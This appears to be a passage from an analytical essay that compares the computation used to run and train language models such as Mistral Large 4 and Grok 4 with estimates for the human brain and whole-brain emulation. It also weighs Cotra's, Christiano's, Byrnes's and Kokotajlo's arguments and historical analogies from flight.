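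*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* concludes prematurely that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. Human-level AI had not arrived when the piece appeared, and 2050 is still decades away. The forecasts also don't all concern the same event. Cotra's definition requires AI to raise economic growth tenfold, and a system could do most office work without doing that.

Evidence about the horizon length is also hard to interpret, because Cotra defines it as the length of a training example, not of the tasks a finished model can do. Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, and were starting to manage tasks lasting hours, without being transformative. However, developers train language models largely to predict the next word, so if such models can work for hours, that is some evidence that short examples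 can teach long tasks. That evidence is weaker because developers also train the models on longer problems.

The training requirement, which depends on the brain figure, remains untested. *Takeoff speeds update* lowers it from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP, a larger change than raising the brain figure from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP per second would make to the lifetime anchor. The reduction was based on the observation that AI systems could already automate an estimated 1 to 10 per cent of the tasks in AI research, not on a new estimate of the brain's computing power. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept the structure of Cotra's model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation AGI would need.

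## Machine-learning systems measured against the brain figures

AI systems that companies already run provide another check on the brain figures. If a machine does part of a person's work at 10^13 FLOP/s, then that part doesn't require 10^19 FLOP/s. The evidence is only observational, because developers build models to be useful rather than to find the least computation a task needs. Their models differ in design, training data and training method as well as in size.

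### The computation needed to run a language model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of a word in English. To produce a token, the model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, so each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on AI that interprets heart recordings, uses the usual convention and counts the pair as 2 FLOP. Running a model therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

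Many recent models use only a small part of themselves for each token. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which Mistral (2026) says 52 billion are active. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and at each step it uses four of them plus one shared expert. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, it needs

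2 × 52 billion × 50 = 5.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is about 190 times lower than the functional estimate of 10^15, about 60,000 times lower than the event-driven count with five-compartment neurons, and about 2.7 million times lower than the clock-driven emulation count of 1.4 × 10^19.

The assumed speed is ordinary. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens per second for a Chinese model with 49 billion active parameters, which works out to 7.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

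The two-FLOP rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with earlier ones. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the cost of attention per new token as

4 × layers × heads × width of each head × tokens of earlier text

where a head is one of several sets of comparisons that each layer makes in parallel. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers and 64 heads, each 128 numbers wide, this comes to about two million FLOP for every token of earlier text. After 50,000 tokens, attention would take about as much computation as Mistral Large 4's active parameters do. After a million tokens, the most that Mistral Large 4 can handle, it would take nearly 20 times as much, and generating 50 tokens per second would need about 10^14 FLOP/s. That is still a tenth of the functional estimate.

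One reply also uses only a small part of the computing power of the hardware that runs the model. News.at reports that all the examples in Mistral's documentation run on eight GPUs. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, their combined rated speed would be about 1,500 times what one reply needs. The model needs that many GPUs mainly to hold its parameters, and the spare computing power can serve other users.

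### What to compare with a second of thought

The ratio of 190 compares one second of the model's time with one second of a person's, but the model writes 50 tokens in that second and a person writes perhaps one. Cotra's "subjective second" corrects for this by comparing the two over the amount of material a person handles in a second, which is about five tokens for reading. The table makes several such comparisons for Mistral Large 4, leaving out the computation used for attention.

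| What the model does in one second | Tokens | FLOP | Times below 10^15 | Times below 1.4 × 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes as much as a person | 1 | 10^11 | 10,000 | 130 million |
| Reads as much as a person | 5 | 5 × 10^11 | 2,000 | 27 million |
| Writes at the assumed speed | 50 | 5 × 10^12 | 190 | 2.7 million |
| Reads a long document quickly | 10,000 | 10^15 | 1 | 13,000 |

In the last row, the model uses as much computation as the functional estimate gives for a brain, but it reads in one second what a person would take more than half an hour to read. A FLOP/s figure for a language model therefore means little unless the model's speed is also given.

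Matching the number of words doesn't fully solve the problem, because people think before they write. Recent models do something similar by generating long passages of intermediate reasoning that the user may never see. A harder question can take many times as many tokens as an easy one, which raises the total FLOP while the FLOP/s stay roughly the same.

Comparing the computation each needs for a whole task is therefore more informative. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page of independent test results, covers an index of nine evaluations, including office work, programming and physics. Mistral Large 4 took an average of 15 minutes and cost $2.06 per task at its high reasoning setting, compared with 11.3 minutes and $1.41 at the medium setting. The extra reasoning raised its score from 23 to 26.

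At 50 tokens per second, the model generates 45,000 tokens in 15 minutes, which takes about 5 × 10^15 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much in five seconds. But the model also has to process input, and in this kind of work it may process far more tokens than it generates. The price of $2.06 puts a rough upper limit on that input. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens of new input, its cheapest rate for tokens that pass through the whole network, so the input could be at most 2.9 million tokens. Processing them would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or five minutes of the same brain's activity. Attention to long documents could multiply this several times.

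If a person needed an hour for such a task, the functional estimate would put the brain's computation at 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 12 times the model's upper limit. The clock-driven emulation would need 5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 160,000 times that limit. Long reasoning and heavy reading can therefore close most of the apparent gap between a language model and the functional estimate, but they barely reduce the gap between the model and an emulation. The one-hour figure is only an illustration, and a fair comparison would also count failed attempts by both the person and the model.

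Running several copies has a similar effect. Developers can split a problem among many copies, or have every copy attempt it and keep the best answer. About 190 copies of Mistral Large 4 writing at once would use 10^15 FLOP/s, so a system that needed all of them to replace one person would use as much computing power as the functional estimate. Reaching the clock-driven count would take 2.7 million copies.

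The comparison with a brain should exclude copies of a model that serve different customers. Epoch AI describes a data centre with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At the H100's matrix rate, that is 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, 50 times the clock-driven count, but a data centre that size can handle a vast number of separate conversations.

### Training runs and the lifetime anchor

Without Cotra's adjustments, the lifetime anchor is 10^24 FLOP, or about 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s. Developers had passed it by 2022, when Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. At the clock-driven count, 32 years would take 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, far more than any known training run has used.

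| Model | Training FLOP | Lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s | Share of one lifetime at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 | 0.02% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 0.15% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | 1% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | 3% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 4% |

All of these estimates come from Epoch AI. It rates its Grok 3 figure as high-precision and its Claude Opus 4 figure, which it inferred partly from related models, as speculative. For some closed models, it estimates training compute from their test scores. When it tried this method on models whose training compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

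The leading closed models of 2026 are even harder to place. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would take around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) notes that developers often treat training compute as proprietary, so the lack of a larger known run probably reflects secrecy more than a pause in growth.

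Outsiders have to guess how much compute was used to train recent models. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, used roughly 10 to 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, or 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five large developers use, but those totals combine research, training and serving customers, so they can't be used to isolate the compute for any one model.

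Meta published the size of Llama 3.1-405B, so the computation for both running and training it can be compared with the brain figures. All 405 billion parameters are active, so running it at 50 tokens per second takes 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 1/25 of the functional estimate. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 38 times the lifetime anchor. The ratio to the brain figure is therefore nearly a thousand times higher for training than for running. Cotra had raised her lifetime anchor by about the same factor. The close match depends on the assumed speed, but her correction was in the right direction.

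The largest training runs also exceed one of the emulation totals. An event-driven emulation with five-compartment neurons would take 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP to simulate 32 years, less than Grok 4 took to train. Language models need far less computation than emulations to run, but this advantage doesn't extend to training them. The emulation would still take more computation to use, because a developer trains a model once and can then run it for millions of people.

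Training compute is also an unreliable guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's initial training used more data than any other model's, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. Those companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find such improvements, and estimates of a model's final training run don't include it.

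### What AI systems could do by late 2026

The organisation METR tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, and measures them by the length of task they can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

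Progress in mathematics was even faster. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025, according to the news site QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set in September 2026.

Reliability lagged behind. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

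The systems with the best results are closed, so outsiders can't calculate how much computing power they use, as they can for Mistral Large 4. At 50 tokens per second, a model would need ten trillion active parameters to use 10^15 FLOP/s on them, and a closed model could conceivably be within a factor of ten of that. To use 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, as a clock-driven emulation would, it would need 1.4 × 10^17 active parameters, more than 800 for every synapse in the brain. Storing them as 16-bit numbers would take about 3.5 million H100s, so we can be confident that no company is running a single copy of a language model that uses anything like that much computing power.

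### Whether the brain estimates predicted this

In 2023, Christiano argued that it was not really a coincidence that AI became impressive when its computation approached the brain's. He thought a brain does 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s of productive computation. He estimated that GPT-3 used about 10^12 FLOP/s when writing one token per second, counting four FLOP per parameter instead of two. That was two or three orders of magnitude below the brain, and GPT-3 was starting to show some human-like abilities. He expected the trend to continue as models grew and became more efficient, a view he had given a probability of about 50 per cent in 2017. He thought biological anchors had been a fairly good guide to progress in machine learning, compared with what people might have expected.

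Models released since then with published sizes only partly support this. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion and is far more capable, so ability rose while computation per token fell by two-thirds. Training compute rose from about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, and reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer. Ability clearly doesn't track FLOP per token, but Christiano's expectation may still hold for the computation in a whole task, or for closed models that are much larger than the open ones.

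A sceptic could reply that the match is a coincidence or results from flexible comparisons. The same model runs at 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP/s, depending on how fast someone chooses to have it work. Carlsmith's range for the brain also spans four orders of magnitude, and emulation figures extend much further. With ranges this wide, someone was likely to find a match. Some comparisons also mix up units, for example by comparing GPT-3's total training FLOP with a brain's FLOP per second.

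The timing of AI progress is weak evidence for the same reason. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases a thousandfold in a little over four years. If two forecasters had both expected capable AI when a training run matched the brain's computation over a human lifetime, but one used 10^15 for the brain and the other 10^18, their dates would have differed by only about four years during this period. Christiano thought that biological anchors could date AI to within about ten years at best, and that they were becoming less useful as advanced AI approached. The anchors' record is better evidence against very low or very high brain figures than for 10^15 in particular. For instance, a forecaster who used 10^10 would have expected a lifetime's worth of training to take only 10^19 FLOP, which is what the image-recognition network in Carlsmith's example used.

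Models like Mistral Large 4 don't show that Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is too high. If a system running at 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s could do everything a person can, 10^15 would be at least 190 times more than necessary. But current systems don't match people on every task, and the missing abilities might take more computation than the ones they have. Carlsmith offered 10^15 as an amount that is probably enough, which is consistent with a system that uses less computation to do part of the work.

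The shortfall in ability doesn't show that 10^15 is right, either. More computation per second might close it, but so might better training, more memory or a way of learning from experience after training ends. Mistral Large 4 has one parameter for roughly every 160 synapses in the brain. How much that matters depends on how many synapses the brain uses to store each piece of information. If the brain needs hundreds because it uses the same knowledge in many separate calculations, a computer could store that knowledge once and reuse it. But current models may lack storage capacity if each synapse holds something distinct, and more FLOP/s would not supply it.

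FLOP/s may therefore be the wrong measure for predicting when AI will match people, but still useful for comparing how much computing power two systems need. The uncertainty about the missing abilities matters less for that comparison, because language models use so much less computation than emulations. If full human ability took 1,000 times as much computation per second as Mistral Large 4 uses, it would need 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, five times the functional estimate. The event-driven emulation with five-compartment neurons would still need about 60 times as much as that, and the clock-driven one 2,700 times as much. Only the event-driven emulation with point neurons, at 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, would be close, and nobody has shown that such a simple model would work.

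## Training a model compared with copying a brain that has already learned

Comparing only the computation needed to run each system favours machine learning, because it leaves out the computation needed to train the model first. An adult brain has already learned from decades of experience, starting from what evolution gave it at birth, so an accurate copy would have its abilities without repeating that learning.

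Carlsmith describes training as turning computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about five million games. The builders of an emulation would instead copy their software from brain tissue. Whether this saved computation overall would depend on how much computation the copying took and how long they ran the emulation.

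### The break-even point

Suppose a model and an emulation do the same work in the same time, but the emulation takes less computation to set up and more to run. Their totals are equal after a running time of

t = (C_training − C_setup) / (E − M)

where C_training is the model's training compute, C_setup is the computation needed to create the emulation, and E and M are the FLOP/s needed to run the emulation and the model. Until then, the emulation has used less computation in total. The running time covers all copies together, so ten copies running for a year count as ten years.

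The table uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP for training, roughly the estimate for Grok 4, and an assumed zero for setting up the emulation. The model runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for a trillion active parameters at 50 tokens per second. The results are simple arithmetic from these figures, not published estimates.

| Emulation | FLOP/s | Running time until the totals meet |
|---|---|---|
| Clock-driven, five-compartment neurons | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.1 years |
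| Event-driven, five-compartment neurons | 3.2 × 10^17 | 50 years |
| Event-driven, point neurons | 2 × 10^16 | 800 years |
| Simplified copy at the functional estimate | 10^15 | 17,600 years |

The 1.1-year figure applies if the program updates every synapse at every time step. The figure rises to 50 years if the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second on average. The 800-year figure also requires simulated neurons to work properly without dendrites. The last row applies only if an emulation can perform as well as a person when each synapse has just a fixed weight, which nobody has shown to be possible.

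The computation needed to run the model has little effect on the first three results. If ten copies of the model were needed to do the work of one emulation, M would rise to 10^15, but the 50 years would hardly change. In the last row, the two systems would then use equal computation per second, so the emulation would keep its advantage indefinitely. A larger training run would make more difference, since at 5 × 10^27 FLOP every time in the table would be ten times longer.

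If the emulation were useful, its owners would probably run many copies, which together could accumulate fifty years of running time quickly. A thousand copies would reach the break-even point in 18 days, or in ten hours if they were clock-driven. The computation used to train a widely used model is also small when divided among its copies. If a million copies ran for a year, training would add about 16 per cent to the computation each one used.

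The table also makes the emulation look less demanding than it is, because it counts every FLOP as equal. At the H100's rated speed for matrix arithmetic, the training run would take about 15,800 chip-years (one chip-year is one chip working for a year). An event-driven emulation with five-compartment neurons needs about 34,000 H100s just to store its synapses, so it would use as many chip-years as the training run in less than six months. The simplified copy needs about 13,000 chips for storage and would take about 15 months, compared with 17,600 years when counting FLOPs. Real training runs are slower than the rated speed. At half that speed, both times would double, and hardware with cheaper memory would lengthen them further.

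### The computation needed to create an emulation

The assumption that set-up takes no computation is unrealistic. After scanning a brain, the builders would have to trace each neuron through the images and find its synapses. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a scan with a resolution of 10 nanometres would contain 10^21 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A method that uses relatively little computation takes about 1,000 FLOP per voxel, or 10^24 FLOP in total. Flood-filling networks, which start at a point inside a neuron and work outwards, take about 100 times as much, or 10^26 FLOP.

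The cheaper method would use 0.2 per cent as much computation as the training run. Flood-filling would use 20 per cent as much, reducing the 50 years in the table to 40. The memo gives an upper end of 300 H100-years, but its figures for flood-filling imply about 3,300.

Those totals leave out the work of correcting mistakes such as two neurons joined together or one cut in half. If an AI model running at 10^14 FLOP/s spent one minute checking each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, the checking would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the whole training run. The builders would also have to align images from about 1.2 million blocks of tissue, and the memo found no good public estimate of the computation for that.

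Finding the rules for how neurons change could take much more work. A scan shows the brain at one moment, but an emulation that learns must also calculate how each synapse changes with experience. One approach is to grow neurons in a laboratory, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen time and measure the molecules inside. Measuring a neuron this way destroys it, so each experiment shows only one moment.

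The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million. It suggests that a million might be enough if researchers could study each type of neuron separately, but 100 million or more might be needed if the rules depend heavily on context. Nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

Researchers could instead simulate the chemistry. The memo starts from a 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues of a dendritic spine, a tiny bulge on a dendrite that receives signals at a synapse. The simulation tracked about 1,000 molecules for ten seconds of biological time and took about 2,400 hours of work by a single processor core. The memo then makes three adjustments:

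- It multiplies the time by 100 to 1,000, because the changes involved in learning take minutes to hours.
- It multiplies by another 10 to 100 to include more of the relevant chemistry.
- It assumes that one H100 could do the work of about 100 processor cores, although nobody has yet adapted the software to run on GPUs.

The result is 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP for each "virtual measurement", or 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP for 10,000 of them. This is a rough estimate made with an AI model's help, and its FLOP figures appear to be about four times too high for the GPU-hours it gives. The published total for 10,000 measurements is 0.2 to 20 times the compute of the training run, or about 0.05 to 5 times after correcting for this discrepancy.

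At the low end of the published range, the event-driven emulation's advantage would last about 40 years instead of 50. At the high end, setting up the emulation would take more computation than training the model, so the emulation would have no advantage even at the start.

Ten thousand measurements may also be too few. The memo suggests that researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than laboratory measurements, because a simulation records the whole course of a reaction. If a million laboratory measurements were enough, 10,000 to 100,000 simulations might be too, and running 100,000 would take 10^27 to 10^29 FLOP. But better algorithms could considerably reduce the computation each simulation needs, because current ones follow individual molecules in steps of about a microsecond.

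According to the memo, laboratory experiments will probably be cheaper for now. A team that relied on them would need little computation to find the rules but would still have to pay for the experiments, so a comparison in FLOP would leave out much of the cost. At $2 per GPU-hour, the training run would cost about $280 million if the H100s ran at their full rated speed, or $1.1 billion at a quarter of that speed. The memo's estimate for the brain scan alone is roughly $4 billion. On these figures, setting up the emulation would cost more than training the model, even if the set-up took no computation.

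Some of this work would not have to be repeated. Many emulations could use the same general rules for how neurons change, although each new person would need a separate scan. Copies of a single emulation would use the same rules and the same scan.

### What the training figure leaves out

The 5 × 10^26 FLOP figure covers one successful training run, not the experiments and failed runs before it. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Steve Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, guesses that developing a transformative model with a brain-like learning algorithm might take only one or two full-length runs, plus many smaller studies. He believes that GPT-3 had a single full run and that its developers chose its settings by extrapolating from smaller models.

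One case from 2020 is a weak basis for estimating the research behind current models. If experiments and failures brought the total computing to ten times that of the final training run, the advantage would last 11 years for the clock-driven emulation and 500 years for the event-driven emulation with five-compartment neurons. A fair comparison would also count the experiments and failures behind an emulation. Its builders might have to practise on several animal brains first. They might also cut up a brain and then find that the scan had missed something essential.

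Developers also replace their models. If training compute grows fivefold from one model to the next, training all the earlier models takes only about 25 per cent as much compute as training the latest. If a developer instead repeated a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each year, it would use slightly more computation than one clock-driven emulation running continuously, which uses 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and as much as 50 event-driven emulations with detailed neurons.

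Data is harder to express in FLOP. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote for other reasons, so the training computation doesn't include the effort of writing it. If a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, the total should include that computation. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that emulation, by contrast, needs specially produced measurements of neural tissue, which only a few thousand laboratories worldwide can supply.

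### Evolution or a lifetime

Cotra estimates that evolution took 10^41 FLOP, far more computation than any training run. If a machine-learning developer had to repeat evolution's search, even a clock-driven emulation could run for more than 200 trillion years before its total computation exceeded the developer's. Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that a developer won't have to, because AI training corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime.

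He compares the genome to the source code for a learning program, a lifetime's learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. In this analogy, engineers take the place of evolution because they write the source code. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope also considers evolution a bad analogy for AI training and compares training to learning within a lifetime.

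Byrnes's argument depends partly on which programs an automated search is good at finding. Automated search works well for programs that run quickly but are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms fit this description poorly because they rest on fairly simple principles and can take a long time to run. Each attempt might take weeks or months if it had to build up an understanding of the world from nothing. Byrnes thinks programmers would inspect the results and improve the algorithm themselves instead of waiting for a blind search to do it. Even AlphaStar used a learning algorithm that people had designed, except perhaps for some of its settings.

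If training took only 10^24 FLOP, the total for a lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s, a clock-driven emulation would lose its advantage after 20 hours and an event-driven one with detailed neurons after 36 days. The simplified copy would keep its advantage for about 35 years. But tracing the neurons in the scan would also take 10^24 FLOP, even with the method that needs less computation, and this would cancel the advantage in all three cases.

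Byrnes rejects Cotra's thousandfold increase in the lifetime figure. He argues that an algorithm that learned as the brain does should need about as much experience as a brain, and that Carlsmith already converted the brain's activity into computer operations in his estimate. A further increase because human technology is less efficient than biology would count the same inefficiency twice.

The objection to double counting is reasonable for hardware, but it doesn't address how much experience is needed, because Carlsmith's figure is a rate of computation. Byrnes's answer on experience depends on finding the brain's learning algorithm. He assumes that this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand it, and that they will eventually discover it. A commenter asked why anyone should accept these assumptions, and Byrnes replied that he was arguing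 only about what would follow from them.

Current developers don't have such an algorithm, since Grok 4 took about 500 lifetimes' worth of computation to train and still doesn't match people at everything. Byrnes makes a good case for leaving evolution's 10^41 FLOP out of the training estimate, but for existing methods the break-even formula should use the amount of computation developers need for training, not 10^24 FLOP.

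Copying an adult brain may still spare engineers from working out how to guide its learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal that evolution built many specialised cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. These are measures of error or success that guide learning. A working emulation of an adult would include the results of that training. Byrnes expects engineers to begin with simple reward functions and improve them by trial and error. If each trial needed a long training run, finding good reward functions could take many times the computation of a single lifetime.

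### An emulation that cannot go on learning

Builders could avoid most of the work on learning rules by fixing every synapse at the strength it had in the scan. The two 2025 models do essentially this, so neither can form new memories.

A fixed emulation might also have trouble thinking. Byrnes writes that a mind that couldn't update its knowledge would be "like an amnesiac". He argues that people constantly update what they know while solving a problem or holding a conversation, and that what they learn in the first few minutes can be essential to what they do next.

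Language models also usually have fixed parameters once training ends, and they are still useful. Their training prepares them to use earlier text in a conversation without changing those parameters. A brain relies partly on changes at its synapses, so fixing the synapses removes part of how it normally works. Still, Byrnes doubted that GPT-3 could keep expanding its knowledge without further training, if only because it could take in a limited amount of text at once. Later models accept far more text, but still a finite amount.

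A fixed emulation that ran for 50 years would not gain 50 years of experience. If it behaved sensibly for only a minute, its owners could divide that time into about 26 million one-minute sessions, each starting from the same state, which might be useful for quick judgements. Notes could carry some information from one session to the next, but the emulation would have to reread them each time, and it couldn't gradually become skilled at a new job.

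An emulation with the right learning rules would be much more valuable. Byrnes gives the example of an adult brain, copied and run forward in time, to show that a program can start with a lot of knowledge and keep adding to it. He doubts that ordinary training would easily produce such a program, because the more a model already knows, the less it gains from learning during a task. If he is right, the break-even formula undervalues the emulation, because it assumes that both systems can do the same work.

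Learning also increases the computing power needed to run the emulation. With learning rules that depend on spike timing and on calcium, updated 100 times a second, the event-driven emulation with detailed neurons would need about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and its advantage would last 33 years instead of 50. Updating calcium 1,000 times a second would reduce this to nine years. If finding the rules took another 10^26 FLOP, these periods would fall to about 27 and seven years, and if it took 10^28 FLOP, there would be no advantage.

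## Cases where engineers departed from biology or copied it

Nobody has built a human brain emulation, so nobody knows everything it would require, and some writers look to history for guidance. They note that aeroplanes don't flap their wings and cars don't have legs. In their view, engineers usually produce useful machines sooner and more cheaply with their own designs than by closely imitating an organism, so AI should arrive before emulation and cost less.

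This is an inference from a reference class, a set of past cases that someone considers similar enough to a new case to predict it. The prediction depends on which cases the set includes. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, a plan by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists 32 candidate problems, from swimming to storing energy. For each, the group wanted to record how long engineers took to match evolution, how efficient their first matching design was, and how closely it resembled the organism.

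A list comparing artificial devices with natural organs is more likely to include successes than failures. Christiano, whose comparisons fed into Cotra's forecast, noted that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless, so few people try to build one. He couldn't include most of the liver's functions because nobody understands them well enough to replace them.

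The argument also treats three claims as one: that the engineered machine worked sooner, cost less to build, and used less energy to run. A machine can do well on one of these measures and very poorly on another.

### Flight

Many would-be aviators copied the flapping of birds, but the engineered fixed-wing design worked sooner, by decades at least. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley proposed separating the two jobs of a flapping wing, using a fixed wing for lift and another device for thrust. The Wright brothers flew a powered machine of this kind in 1903. A German machine of 1942 had small flapping wings, but a large fixed wing held it up. In 2006 a University of Toronto aircraft with flapping main wings stayed up for 14 seconds, with help from a small jet engine.

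Building costs are harder to compare. The Wrights spent about $1,000, while Samuel Langley, who also chose fixed wings, had $50,000 from the US War Department and never got a pilot into the air. Costs can evidently differ more between two teams using the same basic design than one would expect between different designs, based on the argument from history.

AI Impacts (2020) compared the energy efficiency of two flying animals with that of ten flying machines, using two measures. One is the flyer's mass multiplied by the distance it covers per unit of energy. The other is distance per unit of energy alone, which favours very light flyers.

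| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aircraft) | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar drone) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

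AI Impacts concludes that engineers beat evolution on the energy-efficiency measure that includes mass, but this conclusion rests entirely on an incorrect score for the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone. *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (AI Impacts, 2022) divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in a single battery charge, although sunlight recharged the batteries along the way. It also gives the flight's duration as 26 days, which was the previous record. The US Army statement it quotes gives 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the drone drained its batteries once a night, its score falls from 111.7 to about 1.8, which is within the range of scores for the albatross. Counting the sunlight that powered the drone by day would lower the score further.

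The older version of the comparison, which AI Impacts wrote before adding the Zephyr, is therefore a better guide. That version, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), found the best animal two to eight times as efficient as the best machine when the measure accounts for mass, and 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient when it doesn't. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, summarises them as "Evolution mostly won" and estimates that a monarch can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. The figures are rough because they leave out the energy the animals take from the wind, and because researchers sometimes estimate a butterfly's performance using dead butterflies balanced with plasticine.

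The Wright Flyer shows that a machine can be useful long before it is efficient. It needed about 50 times as much energy as an albatross to move the same weight the same distance, but it still started an industry. The 747 narrowed the gap to about four times.

Whether flight counts as a departure from biology is open to dispute. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* points out that the Wrights spent a lot of time studying birds, helped develop simple models of lift and refined them in wind tunnels. Unlike balloonists, the Wrights copied the principle of the wing, but they rejected flapping, so they can serve as an example of either borrowing from biology or departing from it. Engineers still borrow from birds to refine the fixed wing. An albatross locks its wings at the shoulder on long flights and unlocks them in gusts, and Airbus' *The albatross is inspiring tomorrow's aircraft wings*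 (2019) describes a test aircraft with hinged tips that flap freely and make up as much as a third of the wing's length.

### Kokotajlo's argument from birds and planes

Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the complexity, mystery and efficiency of the brain are almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, could do everything a person can, evolution would still have produced the brain we have. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, and predators would probably kill an animal with a much longer childhood before it matured.

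His reasoning is easy to put in terms of probability. Learning that the brain is complicated should change the odds that a simple design works by the ratio

P(complicated brain, if a simple design works) / P(complicated brain, if no simple design works)

If evolution produces complicated brains whether or not intelligence requires the complexity, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the brain's complexity is little evidence that intelligence requires it. So a list of things that brains do and AI systems don't is no argument by itself. A critic has to show that a particular feature is necessary and that engineers won't find it soon after their networks match the brain in size and training. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument about the ability to learn from few examples but says he doesn't accept it yet. He suspects someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about flight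 control.

This refutes a bad argument for pessimism, but it doesn't show that a simple design exists. To argue that one does, Kokotajlo relies on power-to-weight ratios that his assistant collected for historical engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure, as he had guessed before seeing the data. He concludes that the Wrights' insights made them the first to fly but didn't determine the decade in which powered flight arrived.

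Flight is only one invention, and the engine data has gaps. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and wanted someone to check whether flight was typical. The optimist in his essay expects human-level AI within a few years of the first network that is as large as a brain and trained for as long as a human lifetime. This is also hard to test, because Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined. Assuming the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, training runs first exceeded a human lifetime of computation in 2022. But Mistral Large 4 still has 160 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. The optimist's few years may therefore have started four years ago, or they may not have started yet.

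### Chess and Go

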